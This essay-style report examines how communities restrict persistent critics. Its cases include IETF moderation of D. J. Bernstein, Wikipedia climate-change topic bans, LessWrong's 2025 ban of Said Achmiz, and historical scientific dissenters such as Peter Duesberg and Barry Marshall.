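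The survey can't show how common such reviews are among scientists generally. *Quantifying professionalism in peer review*, a later paper on the same problem, describes the sample as self-selecting, and people with a bad review to report may have been more likely to take part. Respondents also estimated the effects themselves. Silbiger and Stubler did not check publication records, and say their study can't establish that the reviews reduced anyone's output.

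Even so, the difference between the groups matters when a community decides whether to tolerate a critic. Members who shrug off insults may honestly report that the critic does no harm, and they are also more likely to still be around to ask.

### Lost hours and avoided subjects

Evidence about lost time is less direct. Smirnov and colleagues cite research showing that Wikipedia's editors spent a growing share of their effort on conflict and coordination, and a shrinking share on new article text. But some of that effort went into useful planning, so it doesn't measure the time lost to quarrelsome people. They also cite a study in which articles were of lower quality when raters saw more conflict on the discussion pages. Politically mixed teams wrote better articles, but this may not contradict that finding, because those teams argued more but less heatedly.

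A research community could get better figures by logging the hours its members spend answering critics. If five members each spend two hours a week answering one critic, that adds up to about 500 hours a year, roughly a quarter of a full-time job. Members could use the log to see whether a critic is taking up a lot of their time or is just irritating, and how many of the hours went into answers that other readers used.

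The hardest harm to measure is that people avoid some subjects, though surveys give some indication of it. Smirnov and colleagues cite research in which women were more likely than men to censor themselves online to prevent harassment. In another study, most women activists who attended Wikipedia editing workshops chose not to continue, and the main reason they gave was safety. Neither result shows which subjects people avoid, or how much of their silence one abrasive person could cause.

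### After a ban

The largest studies of the effects of removal concern Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities. In 2015 Reddit closed several of them, including one devoted to mocking fat people and another to racist abuse of Black people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) examined more than 100 million posts and comments to see what the two groups' members did next. More members than expected stopped using their accounts, and those who stayed used at least 80 percent less hate speech. Many moved into other Reddit communities, but hate speech in those communities did not noticeably increase.

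Some banned groups move together to websites of their own. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two that left Reddit, r/The_Donald and r/Incels. Both groups became smaller and less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but the former members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before. The people who moved may have been the most committed, or they may have become more hostile and radical once nobody outside the group was arguing with them.

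Kumar Bhargav Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit community whose members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Its moderators delete comments that break the rules, for example by being rude. People often calm down after an outburst anyway, so it is hard to tell whether a deletion improves their behaviour. Because moderators take some time to act, some users kept commenting between breaking a rule and having the comment deleted. The researchers used this delay to separate the effect of losing the comment from the effect of having broken the rule. Deletion made users less likely to break the rules again soon afterwards, but the researchers found no evidence that it improved their behaviour in other ways.

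ChangeMyView is the closest of these cases to a research community, because its members come there to disagree. The result suggests that moderators can reduce insults by deleting them, but should not expect the critic to argue better. They could also ask the critic to repost the objection without the insult, which would preserve the part that might be correct.

The Reddit bans are less applicable to research communities. They show that closing a venue can reduce a behaviour without simply moving it elsewhere. But Reddit closed whole communities, and researchers measured success by how much hate speech remained, without having to worry that the banned users might be right about something important. For a research community, the main question is whether its beliefs become more or less accurate after a critic leaves, and none of these studies measured accuracy.

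### How internet engineers withdraw posting rights

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has had to decide what to do about critics with expertise. Anyone may join its mailing lists, and its groups decide by "rough consensus", meaning that they try to answer every objection but do not need everyone to agree. A persistent objector can therefore slow down a lot of work.

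Since 2004, the Task Force has had two procedures for dealing with disruptive participants. The chairs of a working group can suspend someone from its list for 30 days. For a longer or wider restriction, the Task Force's steering group proposes a "posting rights action" and invites public comment before it decides. If it approves the action, the manager of any other list may suspend the person too. For example, the steering group announced a proposed action against Timothy McSweeney in a public *Last Call*. After it approved the action, the manager of another list suspended him over a message that several people thought inappropriate, according to the notice *Posting rights suspension for Timothy McSweeney*.

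*Suspending Posting Rights* (2024), a proposal to replace this procedure, reported that the steering group had used it only six times since 2006. Participants had to discuss one person's faults in public, and the proposal noted that some might think the outcome was already decided. During a 2022 case, Pete Resnick, a participant, suggested a milder version in which moderators would check the person's messages and release the acceptable ones instead of discarding them all. One of the lists involved was important for anyone who wanted to participate fully in the Task Force's work.

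In February 2026 the Task Force published new moderation rules in *IETF Community Moderation* (Eggert and Lear, 2026). Under these rules, participants will treat people "with kindness and grace, but not endless patience". Moderators may slow down someone's posting, check messages before release, issue a warning, or suspend the person for a fixed or indefinite period. They may not delete old messages or bar anyone from meetings. They must tell the list about any suspension longer than fourteen days, and anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal to three authorities in turn.

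Under the new rules, disagreeing with the rough consensus is not disruptive in itself, but two of the examples of disruption could easily apply to persistent skeptics. One is repeatedly arguing against a working group's approved charter, the document that defines its task. This is close to rejecting a core claim. If a group exists to standardise a method, someone who keeps telling its members that nobody should use the method is arguing against the charter. The other is "sealioning", making "incessant requests for evidence or data" while staying superficially polite.

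Both rules address a real problem, because a group can't finish a standard while it is still debating whether to start. But a request for evidence is incessant only if somebody has already answered it adequately, and the people who wrote the answer are likely to think they did. A research community that copied the rule about charters would need somewhere else for people to challenge the charter. At the Task Force, the steering group approves charters, so critics can at least take their objection to somebody outside the working group.

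### The case of D. J. Bernstein

The new rules don't take effect until the steering group approves detailed procedures, so the main action of early 2026 relied on the older rules. It concerned Daniel J. Bernstein, a well-known cryptographer who has filed a series of complaints about how the Task Force handles disagreement.

The formal dispute was about a notice in Bernstein's emails that forbade people to modify them or publish them as a standard. He argues that the Task Force's copyright policy allows contributors to attach such notices. The steering group had warned that it might treat their repeated use as disruption. In November 2025, moderators of the general discussion list partly suspended him for 30 days. Bernstein responded by calling them censors and wrote that they had not even tried to show that his notices disrupted anything.

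On 8 April 2026 the chairs of the group responsible for Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects most web traffic, announced another restriction on D. J. Bernstein. For 30 days they would read his messages before releasing them, which might take up to two working days. Salowey (2026), in *Notice of Moderation for Postings by D. J. Bernstein*, wrote that the chairs had already warned him publicly several times. The rules allowed a complete suspension, but the chairs chose this milder measure, much as Resnick had proposed in the earlier case.

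Task Force participants disagreed about whether these restrictions were sensible. After moderators of the general list took further action that month, Stephen Farrell wrote that they were reacting too harshly to a "useless footer text" and that the series of bans looked silly. Nick Hilliard replied that people would have ignored the footer if it had been the only problem. He objected to what he described as legal threats, accusations of crimes and abusive language, and said it was exhausting when somebody fought over everything. In the same discussion, *List moderator action*, Hopps (2026) wished someone could help Bernstein, who "apparently" had "some expertise worth listening to".

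If Hilliard is right, the chairs' official reason was not what bothered people most. A rule about footers is easy to apply because a message either has the notice or doesn't, whereas people can argue for months about what counts as abuse. But when moderators rely on the easy rule, outsiders find it harder to tell whether they are restricting a notice, a person's manner or an opinion. Bernstein titled one of his appeals a complaint about "censorship of dissent". According to an email from Roman Danyliw, the Task Force's chair, the steering group began its acknowledgement by pointing out that the appeal itself carried the disputed notice. Danyliw later told Bernstein that the group had published a response.

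Bernstein was also restricted on the list of the group drafting the new moderation rules. Bernstein (2025), in *Complaint to AD regarding further censorship of MODPOD list*, accuses both of the group's chairs of censoring him there. Even if the chairs had good reason, the restriction made it harder for someone with direct experience of moderation to comment on the rules.

### Climate change on Wikipedia

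Wikipedia often responds to trouble with a topic ban, which bars someone from editing on one subject but not on the rest of the site. The Wikipedian's blog post *Banned from Wikipedia... Almost* reports that more than 100 editors were under some editing restriction in 2010. Some topic bans don't cover discussion pages, so those editors can still point out mistakes in articles they can't change.

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee used topic bans on climate articles as early as 2005. An editor called Cortonin had long disputed how articles explained the greenhouse effect. According to the committee's findings, which appear in *Keen's misunderstanding?*, he confused the greenhouse metaphor with the science behind it, despite "determined efforts by other editors to inform him". The arbitrators added that this seemed likely to continue. They barred him from climate articles for six months, but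 let him ask to return after three. They gave another editor, JonGwynne, the same topic ban and a three-month ban from the whole site because he had continued to be uncivil after an earlier case, according to the *Arbitration report* (2005) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper.

The committee is supposed to judge conduct rather than content, but its finding about Cortonin shows how hard it is to separate the two. To decide that someone has refused to learn, an arbitrator must first decide that the other side's explanations were right. That was safe with the greenhouse effect, which reference books explain, but would be riskier with a research community's core claim.

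In 2010 the committee dealt with climate change again, and this time its best-known topic ban was on a defender of mainstream science, the former climate modeller William Connolley. He had been on the opposite side from Cortonin in 2005, when the arbitrators acknowledged that he was widely regarded as highly knowledgeable. According to The Wikipedian, the new decision was a judgment of his attitude to editors who disagreed with him, not of the material he wanted to add. The case shows that a community can apply the same rule of conduct to people who defend its core claim, but Wikipedia also lost an expert's work on the subject he knew best.

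The procedure also took a lot of work, lasting about four months and producing a decision of some 36,000 words. Ncmvocalist (2010), in *Climate change case closes after 4 months*, reported a common complaint that arbitrators had engaged too little with the participants, many of whom found it hard to present useful evidence. Arbitrators closed the evidence pages, published a proposed decision a month later, and then received many objections to it. A reader commented that they should have imposed sanctions years earlier.

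Wikipedia now has a quicker route. The Arbitration Committee's page on the *Climate change* decisions lists climate change as a "contentious topic", so any uninvolved administrator may, for up to a year, ban an editor from the topic or from particular pages, limit how often the editor may undo other people's changes, or forbid two editors to interact. This saves a lot of time but leaves the decision to one administrator.

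### What each measure preserves

These measures are hard to rank by severity alone, because they remove different parts of what a critic contributes.

| Measure | What readers still get from the critic | What the community saves |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Everything | Nothing, unless the critic changes |
| Posting limit | The objections the critic considers most important | Time spent on replies |
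| Approval before posting | Messages that moderators find relevant and civil, after a delay | Exposure to insults, at the cost of moderators' time |
| Topic ban | Contributions on other subjects | Quarrels about the banned subject |
| Full ban | Old messages, and work published elsewhere | All further dealings with the critic in that venue |

A warning suits a critic who raises good objections rudely. It fails if the critic thinks the insults are justified, and after several unenforced warnings other members may conclude that moderators will never act.

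Posting limits suit a critic who takes up too much time. Someone cut from twenty comments a week to three has to choose the best three, and moderators don't need to judge whether any of them is correct. But if six members reply to one objection, the critic can answer only three, and readers may take the silence towards the others as a concession. Moderators could avoid this by limiting how many discussions the critic starts, but not replies within them. LessWrong limited Said Achmiz's posting before it banned him.

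Approving messages before they are posted is the most precise way to remove insults, and in the TLS case it still let Bernstein make any technical point the chairs considered relevant. But the chairs may be among the people he is criticising. A moderator from outside the dispute could check the messages instead, and publish how many they rejected and why.

A topic ban on a persistent skeptic of a research community's core claim would remove the criticism in dispute while leaving the person free to comment on everything else. It restricts the critic less than a full ban, but a community that wants to find its mistakes loses nearly as much. It makes more sense for someone who is abusive mainly on one subject and contributes usefully on others.

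A full ban protects members from someone who threatens or harasses them, which lighter measures cannot do reliably. But the community also loses any new objections the critic would have raised. If sympathetic members leave too, the ban can contribute to evaporative cooling, in which the loss of dissenting or moderate members makes the group more uniform.

How long a restriction lasts may matter as much as its type. In a November 2025 discussion, a member of the Task Force's steering group described a restriction that had stayed in force for years. Someone raised the matter at least once a year, but lifting the restriction required another formal action, which the group feared would cause more disruption than it was worth. The group finally acted, partly because restricting a person more or less permanently seemed wrong. Under Eggert and Lear's rules, a person with an indefinite suspension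 can ask to return after a year, and then once a year, but can't appeal a refusal. A 30-day restriction, by contrast, ends unless somebody makes a fresh case for it, so the critic comes back by default and the community has another chance to notice if it misjudged them.

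## Why did LessWrong ban one of its most persistent critics?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, announced a three-year ban on Said Achmiz in August 2025. The forum grew out of essays on reasoning well by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and is now also a leading place to discuss AI safety. The two sides argued mostly in public, so outsiders can check much of what each claimed.

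Achmiz was an insider who had commented since 2010 and helped run two websites that republish LessWrong's writing. He attacked the quality of individual posts, usually by asking authors for a definition or an example. He also attacked the moderators' ideas about how people should talk to one another, but he did not attack the case for AI risk. Raymond Arnold, a moderator, valued him for being "very resistant to getting swept up in fad ideas".

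### Eight years of warnings

*Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka's announcement, lists the main steps.

| When | What happened | Words in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A moderator told Achmiz to change his manner or face a ban. He said he would rather leave than change, but according to Habryka he did neither. | Not given |
| 2018 | Ben Pace, a moderator, wrote a long warning. | 32,000 |
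| New Year, about six years before the ban | Habryka wrote some 40 comments arguing that Achmiz's style was harming the site. | 35,000 |
| 2023 | After a quarrel between Achmiz and the author Duncan Sabien, Arnold limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. | 64,000 |
| Summer 2025 | An author barred Achmiz from commenting on his posts, and members argued about whether authors should have that power. | 61,000 |

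The four threads come to 192,000 words, which would take about 13 hours to read. Habryka estimates from memory that he spent around 100 hours on Achmiz in almost every one of seven years. That would be up to 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. Much of that time went into writing about the forum's norms and discussing them with other members. The estimate covers Habryka's efforts to change Achmiz but leaves out the burden that Achmiz's comments placed on the authors who received them.

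Arnold explained in 2023 why the moderators had found it so hard to act. If moderators punish only comments that score 3 or more for badness on a scale from 0 to 10, someone can do a lot of damage by writing many comments that score 2.5. A moderator who finally reacts to one of those comments then seems to overreact.

The moderators' accounts differ on whether warnings worked. Habryka wrote that Achmiz's behaviour did not change after the official warning. Arnold vaguely recalled that Achmiz had mostly avoided the behaviour for a couple of years. Arnold also called him "law-abiding" and thought he would follow a concrete rule even if he disagreed with it.

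### The price of a question

Habryka's best guess is that writing a critical comment takes about a fifth as long as writing an acceptable answer. At that rate, a critic who spends two hours writing twenty questions is asking authors for ten hours of answers. Habryka thinks this does no harm where people trust each other, but someone who dislikes an author's work could exploit it, much as attackers can bring down a website by flooding it with requests. Critics can also drop out of a discussion without anyone minding, while an author who stops replying seems to have no answer.

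Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz, argues in his 18,000-word essay *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026) that the ratio is irrelevant. It is usually easier to find a fault than to write something without one. In his view, an honest author should welcome questions, since they either reveal a mistake or give the author better grounds for confidence, and readers can vote down the useless ones. Davis describes rewriting one of his own passages with Achmiz's help. Achmiz kept objecting to an analogy Davis liked, and Davis eventually cut it. He thinks the result is clearer, though less engaging.

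The ratio alone does not show whether a question does harm. An answer that takes half an hour to write is worth the effort if it saves a hundred readers a minute of confusion each, but not if nobody reads it. Davis goes too far in calling the ratio irrelevant, because an author with one free evening can't answer every good question. The most important factors are how often a critic's questions improve something and how many people see the result.

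Long exchanges probably do worst by that measure. Habryka says that after about three replies, almost the only people still voting are the moderators and a few very active members, though this is an impression, since he does not look at voting records. Arnold thought in 2023 that Achmiz's first couple of comments on a post were usually worthwhile and that the long arguments did the damage. If so, a limit on replies would have kept most of the benefit. The 2023 limit was of this kind, and Habryka says that Achmiz behaved better for a few months afterwards, but the moderators did not make it permanent.

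Habryka had compared Achmiz to someone who keeps interrupting a seminar with questions that are easy to answer. To test this comparison, Achmiz told readers to find every comment in which he had asked for examples and count how often anyone easily supplied them. If authors seldom could, the comparison would fail. Neither Habryka's announcement nor Davis's essay reports such a count. It would be imperfect evidence, since an author may ignore an easy question, but better than a guess about effort.

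### Must an author reply?

The same words can be a request for help or an accusation. People in a mathematics seminar can hear the tone of a question and remember who has wasted their time before, but new readers on a forum don't know that history. Habryka believes Achmiz's wording let him imply that an author had done something shameful, then say he had only asked a question.

In one of Habryka's examples, from 2018, Achmiz quoted two passages that seemed to conflict from Benjamin Hoffman's post about teaching and added only "Hm." Habryka reads this as an unspoken accusation of breaking a social norm. Davis reads it as an objection to the post's argument, that skills in adventure stories are a poor model for teaching real ones. Readers could reasonably have taken it either way, and one more sentence from Achmiz would have made the meaning clear.

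Habryka's claim that Achmiz refused to do much of the intellectual work in the rest of that thread also does not hold up. Achmiz answered that he had posted more than a dozen further comments there, totaling almost 6,000 words. Davis found that Habryka had called one of them "a great comment" at the time.

The sharpest disagreement was over authors who don't answer questions. In 2020 Achmiz wrote that authors must always respond to simple requests for a definition or an example, and that readers should interpret an author who doesn't as ignorant. Later the same day he explained that somebody else could answer instead, or the author could address the question in later work. In 2023 he added that people should feel free to ignore or vote down any comment they thought useless, including his. Habryka quoted the first statement at length and linked to the explanation in a footnote, so many readers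 will have seen only the harsher version.

The milder version still puts pressure on authors. Achmiz thought simple requests for examples were nearly always worth answering, so an author who ignored one as pointless could expect him to think less of the post. Davis defends this as ordinary reasoning about evidence, because authors who have no answer are more likely to stay silent than authors who have one.

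He is right in principle that silence is evidence an author has no answer, but the evidence may be weak. Suppose authors without an answer stay silent 90 percent of the time, and authors with one stay silent 60 percent of the time because they are busy. A reader who thinks both kinds equally likely should then see a 60 percent chance that a silent author has no answer (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). If authors with an answer receive so many questions that they ignore 85 percent of them, the chance falls to 51 percent. So the more questions a critic asks, the less anyone can learn from an author's failure to reply. Readers who do not allow for this will judge busy authors unfairly.

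Habryka concluded that ignoring Achmiz was not workable, because most readers would never have seen the moderators say that authors owed him no reply. Davis answers that authors could already bar him from commenting on their posts. Members with 50 points of karma, which they earn when others vote for what they write, can bar someone from commenting on their personal blog posts, and those with 2,000 can do the same on their front-page posts. Eight members had barred Achmiz, far more than had barred anyone else.

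According to Habryka, this failed because Achmiz used his own page to attack authors who had barred him, and he and others called one of those authors a coward. Davis examined the comments he thought Habryka meant and found ordinary reasons for them. In these comments, Achmiz had noted that he could no longer reply in a discussion he had joined, corrected what people were saying about him, and argued that the feature helped authors suppress criticism. Davis does not discuss the word "coward".

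An author's power to close one comment section should not stop a critic from writing about the post elsewhere, or the critic would have nowhere to object. But if authors who use the power can expect insults, many will not use it. The power also did not protect members with fewer than 2,000 points on the front page. That group includes almost all newcomers, and on Wikipedia newcomers were the most likely to leave after a hostile message.

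### Who stayed away?

Habryka wrote that Achmiz was by far the most complained-about member, and that "many top authors" had named him as a leading reason they didn't want to post. When Achmiz asked for names in June 2025, Habryka listed Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander, Jacob Falkovich, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and himself, and said there were dozens more.

Davis checked with Alexander, who said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and could not remember any personal experience with him. Habryka replied that Achmiz's name had come up when he and Alexander discussed the site in about 2019, and Alexander later said he basically trusted Habryka's memory. Falkovich had written in 2018 that he used to find Achmiz disagreeable, but that his impression "flipped entirely to become positive" when he learned that the disagreeableness was deliberate. Davis could not reach Yudkowsky.

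Sting (2025), in *Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?*, found no author who had left because of Achmiz, except perhaps Sabien. Sting did not count Sabien because Habryka had said that Achmiz's quarrel with him played no substantial part in the ban. Hoffman, who wrote the 2018 post on teaching, denied in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* that his conflict with Achmiz was a major reason he no longer used the site.

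There is also evidence on the other side. Sabien said in 2023 that he had held back a post because of Achmiz. Van Nostrand, who has also been a moderator, thought it would be good if Achmiz left. Two other members said he made the site worse for them, though one opposed a site-wide ban and the other thought letting authors bar him was a good solution. Habryka also reported roughly a hundred complaints about a sneering atmosphere, most of which did not name Achmiz, and about ten private complaints from active members that named him. He said nobody else who was still active had drawn nearly as many.

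A former reader wrote under Habryka's announcement that they had been afraid of Achmiz, and that he accounted for perhaps an eighth of their decision to drift away. Sabien had encouraged this person to post, and had also offered five dollars to anyone in the same online group who opposed the ban and would post to say so.

The record supports the claim that Achmiz put some people off, but not the claim that many leading authors stayed away mainly because of him. The record may understate the harm, because people who have left rarely return to explain why. Outsiders cannot check the private complaints, and the two names that Davis could check did not clearly fit Habryka's description, which makes the claim about dozens of unnamed others less convincing. Habryka said he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained. Davis replies that if Achmiz was driving authors away,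 we should expect complaints from authors, so it matters whether those complaints exist.

### One person's decision

Habryka considered recruiting impartial judges but decided against it because judging such a case takes a lot of work and people who are good at it are expensive. Panel members also have little at stake, so he expected them to do the job half-heartedly. He thought committees are popular mainly because their decisions are harder to attack. He wanted LessWrong members to be able to talk to the person responsible for the decision and possibly change his mind.

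Habryka adopted some safeguards. He promised a cooling-off period before any ban on an established member, and encouraged colleagues who disagreed to publish their views. Achmiz had two weeks to defend himself in the comments. Anyone who wanted Habryka removed could appeal to Yudkowsky or to the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the site, but nobody else could overturn the ban.

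Even with these safeguards, Habryka was judging a critic of his own work, because many of the arguments that led to the ban were with the moderators about moderation. Achmiz pointed to the announcement's opening, where Habryka wrote that he had tried to get Achmiz to "understand and learn" how to be a good commenter. That wording presents a disagreement as one person's failure to learn. Habryka replied that the words "by my lights" in the same sentence marked it as his own judgment.

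Two members suggested other approaches. Vaniver, who sits on Lightcone's board and weakly supported the ban, had proposed a vote modelled on ostracism in ancient Athens, where citizens could exile someone for ten years. A vote would have shown whether most members wanted Achmiz gone, but most voters would have known little about the case, and a thousand people weighing it could together have spent more hours than the moderators did. Alicorn, a member for sixteen years who liked Achmiz's comments, would have accepted a simple statement that every moderator was tired of dealing with him, but she objected to an elaborate argument that he was objectively at fault.

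Habryka argued that the harder an offence is to catch, the harsher the penalty must be. If moderators catch veiled aggression one time in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times what the offender gains. A commenter objected that offences that are hard to prove also lead to more false accusations, which harsher penalties make more harmful. Habryka agreed that he had left this out.

The moderators then limited where people could dispute the decision. When Sting asked which authors Achmiz had driven away, Habryka took the question off the site's public lists and moved it under his announcement, to stop people from arguing the case again in many places. Readers had received the question well. Davis searched the site's 80 unlisted posts and found no comparable case. Still, LessWrong later hosted Davis's much longer attack on the ban, and Vaniver answered it there in detail.

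### Less criticism, or better?

Wei Dai, one of the site's most highly rated authors, predicted that if moderators discourage quick, low-effort criticism, "you'll just get less criticism not better criticism". He argued that critics gain little from commenting. Readers soon forget a demolished post along with the comment that demolished it, while a mistaken comment remains as an embarrassment under a post that stays popular. A short question is therefore often the only criticism worth a busy reader's time. Wei Dai also learned from weak objections that at least one person had read the post and found nothing worse.

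Habryka expected the opposite. He wrote many critical comments himself and said he was more likely to do so when he did not expect a long fight. He thought good critics on LessWrong did earn respect, and gave Wei Dai as an example. Another member listed several critical comments that had brought thanks, many votes and an offer of a cash reward, and said the ban would hardly change his behaviour.

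Some members did change, or said they would. The member sunwillrise announced a permanent departure in protest, which itself meant less criticism on the site. Several supporters of the ban asked sunwillrise to stay because they thought sunwillrise's comments had Achmiz's virtues without his faults. In *sunwillrise's Shortform*, an undated page, sunwillrise nevertheless suspected that Achmiz had helped "at least a bit" to push away something that well-known authors used to bring to the site. Another member planned to disagree more vigorously because Achmiz no longer would. The reader who had been afraid of him was more likely to try posting again.

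Nine months after the ban, the evidence about its effects was still mostly individual testimony. Davis said he now seldom wrote anything only for LessWrong. A reader who had liked Achmiz's comments said the site had become less useful over the year, but was not sure how much the ban had contributed. Davis's essay gives no figures for posts or critical comments before and after the ban.

Someone could roughly test the ban's effects from the site's public pages by comparing how many first-time authors post again, and how many posts receive a comment that challenges a specific claim, in the year before the ban and the year after. Other changes to the forum would affect both numbers, so it would help to look separately at the kinds of post Achmiz used to comment on most, where the ban should have made the largest difference.

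Vaniver's reply to Davis explains why figures might not end the dispute. He thinks that Davis and Achmiz give no weight to some harms, such as hurt feelings and discouraged authors, while he and Habryka think a forum has to give them some. Davis nearly accepts this description, since he argues that the truth matters more than people's feelings. But if discouraged authors take true ideas elsewhere, even someone who cares only about truth has to count their discouragement as a harm.

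### What carries over to skeptics of a core claim

A persistent skeptic can also exploit the fact that objecting takes less effort than answering, but a community can defend itself more easily than LessWrong's authors could. Achmiz usually asked about a new post, so each author had to write a new answer. A skeptic of a core claim often repeats an old objection, which the community can answer by linking to a reply it has already written.

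Other parts of LessWrong's approach would be riskier. If most established authors accept the core claim and each can bar a skeptic, together they could shut the skeptic out of nearly every discussion without anyone deciding to do so. A community that gives authors this power could keep one open thread on the core claim where authors can't bar anyone.

Habryka also said that Achmiz's work on websites had greatly raised the threshold for banning him. People who think a community's main project is mistaken rarely do years of unpaid work for it, so under the same practice they would probably face a ban sooner than Achmiz did for the same behaviour.

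In the guidance he drew from the case, Habryka warns people who comment a lot but rarely provide value "by the lights of the moderators". Moderators can judge the value of a request for an example fairly well, but they are much less reliable when judging an argument that their core claim is false.

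## What happened to the skeptics whom other sciences shut out?

No one can yet tell whether a young research community's core claim will survive, but historians know how some older disputes ended. Three of them involved a virologist who denied that HIV causes AIDS, two doctors who argued that bacteria cause ulcers, and a famous chemist who refused to believe in a new kind of crystal.

### Peter Duesberg and HIV

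Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, became known for studying a virus that causes cancer in chickens. The US National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1986. The next year he argued in the journal *Cancer Research* that HIV was too weak to cause AIDS. *Farewell to Peter Duesberg, a godfather of scientific disinformation*, a 2026 newspaper column by Hiltzik, quotes him as saying, "That virus is a pussycat." He later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and AZT, the first AIDS drug.

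In 1987 his objection had some merit. HIV is a retrovirus, and retroviruses usually don't kill the cells they infect. Researchers could also find HIV in only a tiny fraction of the blood cells it was supposed to be destroying. They had no good answer until 1993, when two teams found large amounts of HIV in the lymph nodes of patients who had little in their blood.

In 1988 *Science* printed Duesberg's case beside a rebuttal by William Blattner, Robert Gallo and Howard Temin. Researchers also collected evidence that could distinguish his explanation from theirs. Chronicles' *Professor Duesberg Leaves the Lab*, a sympathetic account, claims that the government scientist Anthony Fauci smeared Duesberg instead of debating him.

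| Year published | Whom researchers studied | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | About 1,000 men in San Francisco | Drug use did not explain who developed AIDS, once researchers allowed for HIV |
| 1993 | 715 gay men in Vancouver | All 136 men who developed AIDS had HIV |
| 1995 | British men with haemophilia, a blood-clotting disorder | Among severe cases, yearly deaths rose to 81 per 1,000 in men with HIV and stayed at 8 per 1,000 in the rest |

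The haemophilia study was especially hard for Duesberg to explain. Both groups had the same disease and injected similar clotting products, but some batches contained HIV. Recreational drugs could hardly explain a tenfold difference in deaths. In 1996 doctors in rich countries began combining several drugs that attack HIV, and AIDS deaths in the United States fell by nearly half within a year. Strong evidence against his explanation therefore took six to nine years to arrive.

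Journals and funders had already begun to turn away from Duesberg. In 1993 John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, declined to give him an automatic right of reply to the San Francisco study, saying he had forfeited it by the way he argued. The US National Institutes of Health had given Duesberg a large grant for outstanding investigators in the 1980s but did not renew it, and he struggled to get public money afterwards, even for cancer research.

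Lenzer (2008), in *AIDS "Dissident" Seeks Redemption ... and a Cure for Cancer*, described Peter Duesberg as "all but banished from science". By then he was working on a respectable subject, the theory that cancer begins when cells acquire the wrong number of chromosomes. If reviewers marked down his cancer proposals because of his views on HIV, they acted like O'Connor and Weatherall's simulated researchers, whose distrust over one question spreads to another. The reviewers may also have had sound objections to the proposals themselves.

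### An audience outside science

Duesberg found a more powerful audience in South Africa. President Thabo Mbeki put him on an advisory panel in 2000, together with scientists who held the accepted view. A South African interviewed in Galvin (2026), *Listening to Shadows*, recalls that Mbeki told people to strengthen their immunity by eating better, and called the accepted science a plot by the West and by companies seeking profit. In July 2000, *Nature* published the Durban Declaration, in which more than 5,000 scientists and doctors called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS "clear-cut, exhaustive and unambiguous".

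The government continued to withhold antiretroviral drugs from most patients in public hospitals. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered it to provide a drug that helps prevent mothers from infecting their babies, and a national treatment programme began in 2004.

Researchers estimated the deaths from this delay by comparing South Africa with places that had moved faster. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard used Botswana and Namibia, and concluded that a feasible programme would have prevented more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. Nicoli Nattrass, an economist at the University of Cape Town, used the Western Cape, a province that had introduced the drugs earlier than the national government wanted. She estimated 343,000 avoidable deaths between 1999 and 2007. Both figures depend on how quickly poorer provinces could have expanded treatment, but the totals are similar.

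Nobody can say how many of these deaths would have happened without Duesberg, because Mbeki consulted several people who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and he had political reasons to distrust Western advice. But the journals' refusals did not keep Duesberg's views from a president. *HIV Denial in the Internet Era* (Novella, 2007) describes the internet as an unrefereed medium where such beliefs spread easily. By 2000 scientists had little hope of persuading Duesberg, so the useful question was how to reach the people who were listening to him.

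In 2009 Duesberg and several co-authors disputed the Harvard estimate in *Medical Hypotheses*, a journal that did not use peer review. The publisher withdrew the paper after protests, and complaints led Berkeley to investigate him. Corbyn reports in *AIDS researcher cleared of misconduct* that the university upheld his academic freedom and found no clear evidence that he had broken its rules. Scientists had denied him journal space and money, but he kept his post. He never conceded, and died in January 2026 at 89.

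### Barry Marshall, Robin Warren and ulcers

People who want scientists to listen to outsiders often tell the story of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren. In one version, *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD* (Kao, 2000), the medical community "widely ridiculed" the two Australians for claiming that bacteria, not excess acid, caused stomach ulcers, and Marshall then drank the bacteria, developed ulcers and cured them.

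In 1979, Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed spiral bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. Marshall swallowed a broth of them in July 1984, according to the Lasker Foundation. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, according to Good Morning America (2009), but he did not develop ulcers. His illness supported the claim that the bacteria cause inflammation, but one person drinking them once could not show that they cause most ulcers.

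In 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected Marshall's proposed talk, although it accepted 56 of the 67 proposals it received. But *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published letters by both men that year and their full paper in 1984. The paper showed that people with ulcers usually had the bacteria, but it could not show which came first, since the bacteria might thrive in a stomach that something else had damaged.

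Researchers could settle this by killing the bacteria and seeing whether the ulcers returned. They had to follow patients for at least a year, because ulcers often heal and come back. A group in Dublin published a follow-up study of this kind in 1987. In 1988 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues reported a randomised trial of 100 patients in Perth. Ulcers came back within a year in 84 percent of the patients who still had the bacteria, compared with 21 percent of those who had lost them. In a 1993 Austrian trial, ulcers returned in 8 percent of patients who took antibiotics and 86 percent of those who took a placebo.

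In 1994 an NIH panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with *Helicobacter pylori*. Good trial evidence had come about five years after the first letters on the bacterium, and official acceptance in the United States came after eleven. The first five years seem reasonable for a surprising claim, but the six between the Perth trial and the NIH recommendation are harder to defend.

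Those years mattered to patients. Absolutely Maybe, a blog hosted by the publisher PLOS, cites older estimates that about 10 percent of people in developed countries had ulcers and that about 5 in 100,000 people were dying of them. If that was a yearly rate, it would have meant about 12,000 deaths a year in the United States in the mid-1980s, though painkillers such as aspirin also cause some ulcers. But most of this delay came from doctors who were slow to change their practice after the evidence appeared, not from anyone shutting Marshall out.

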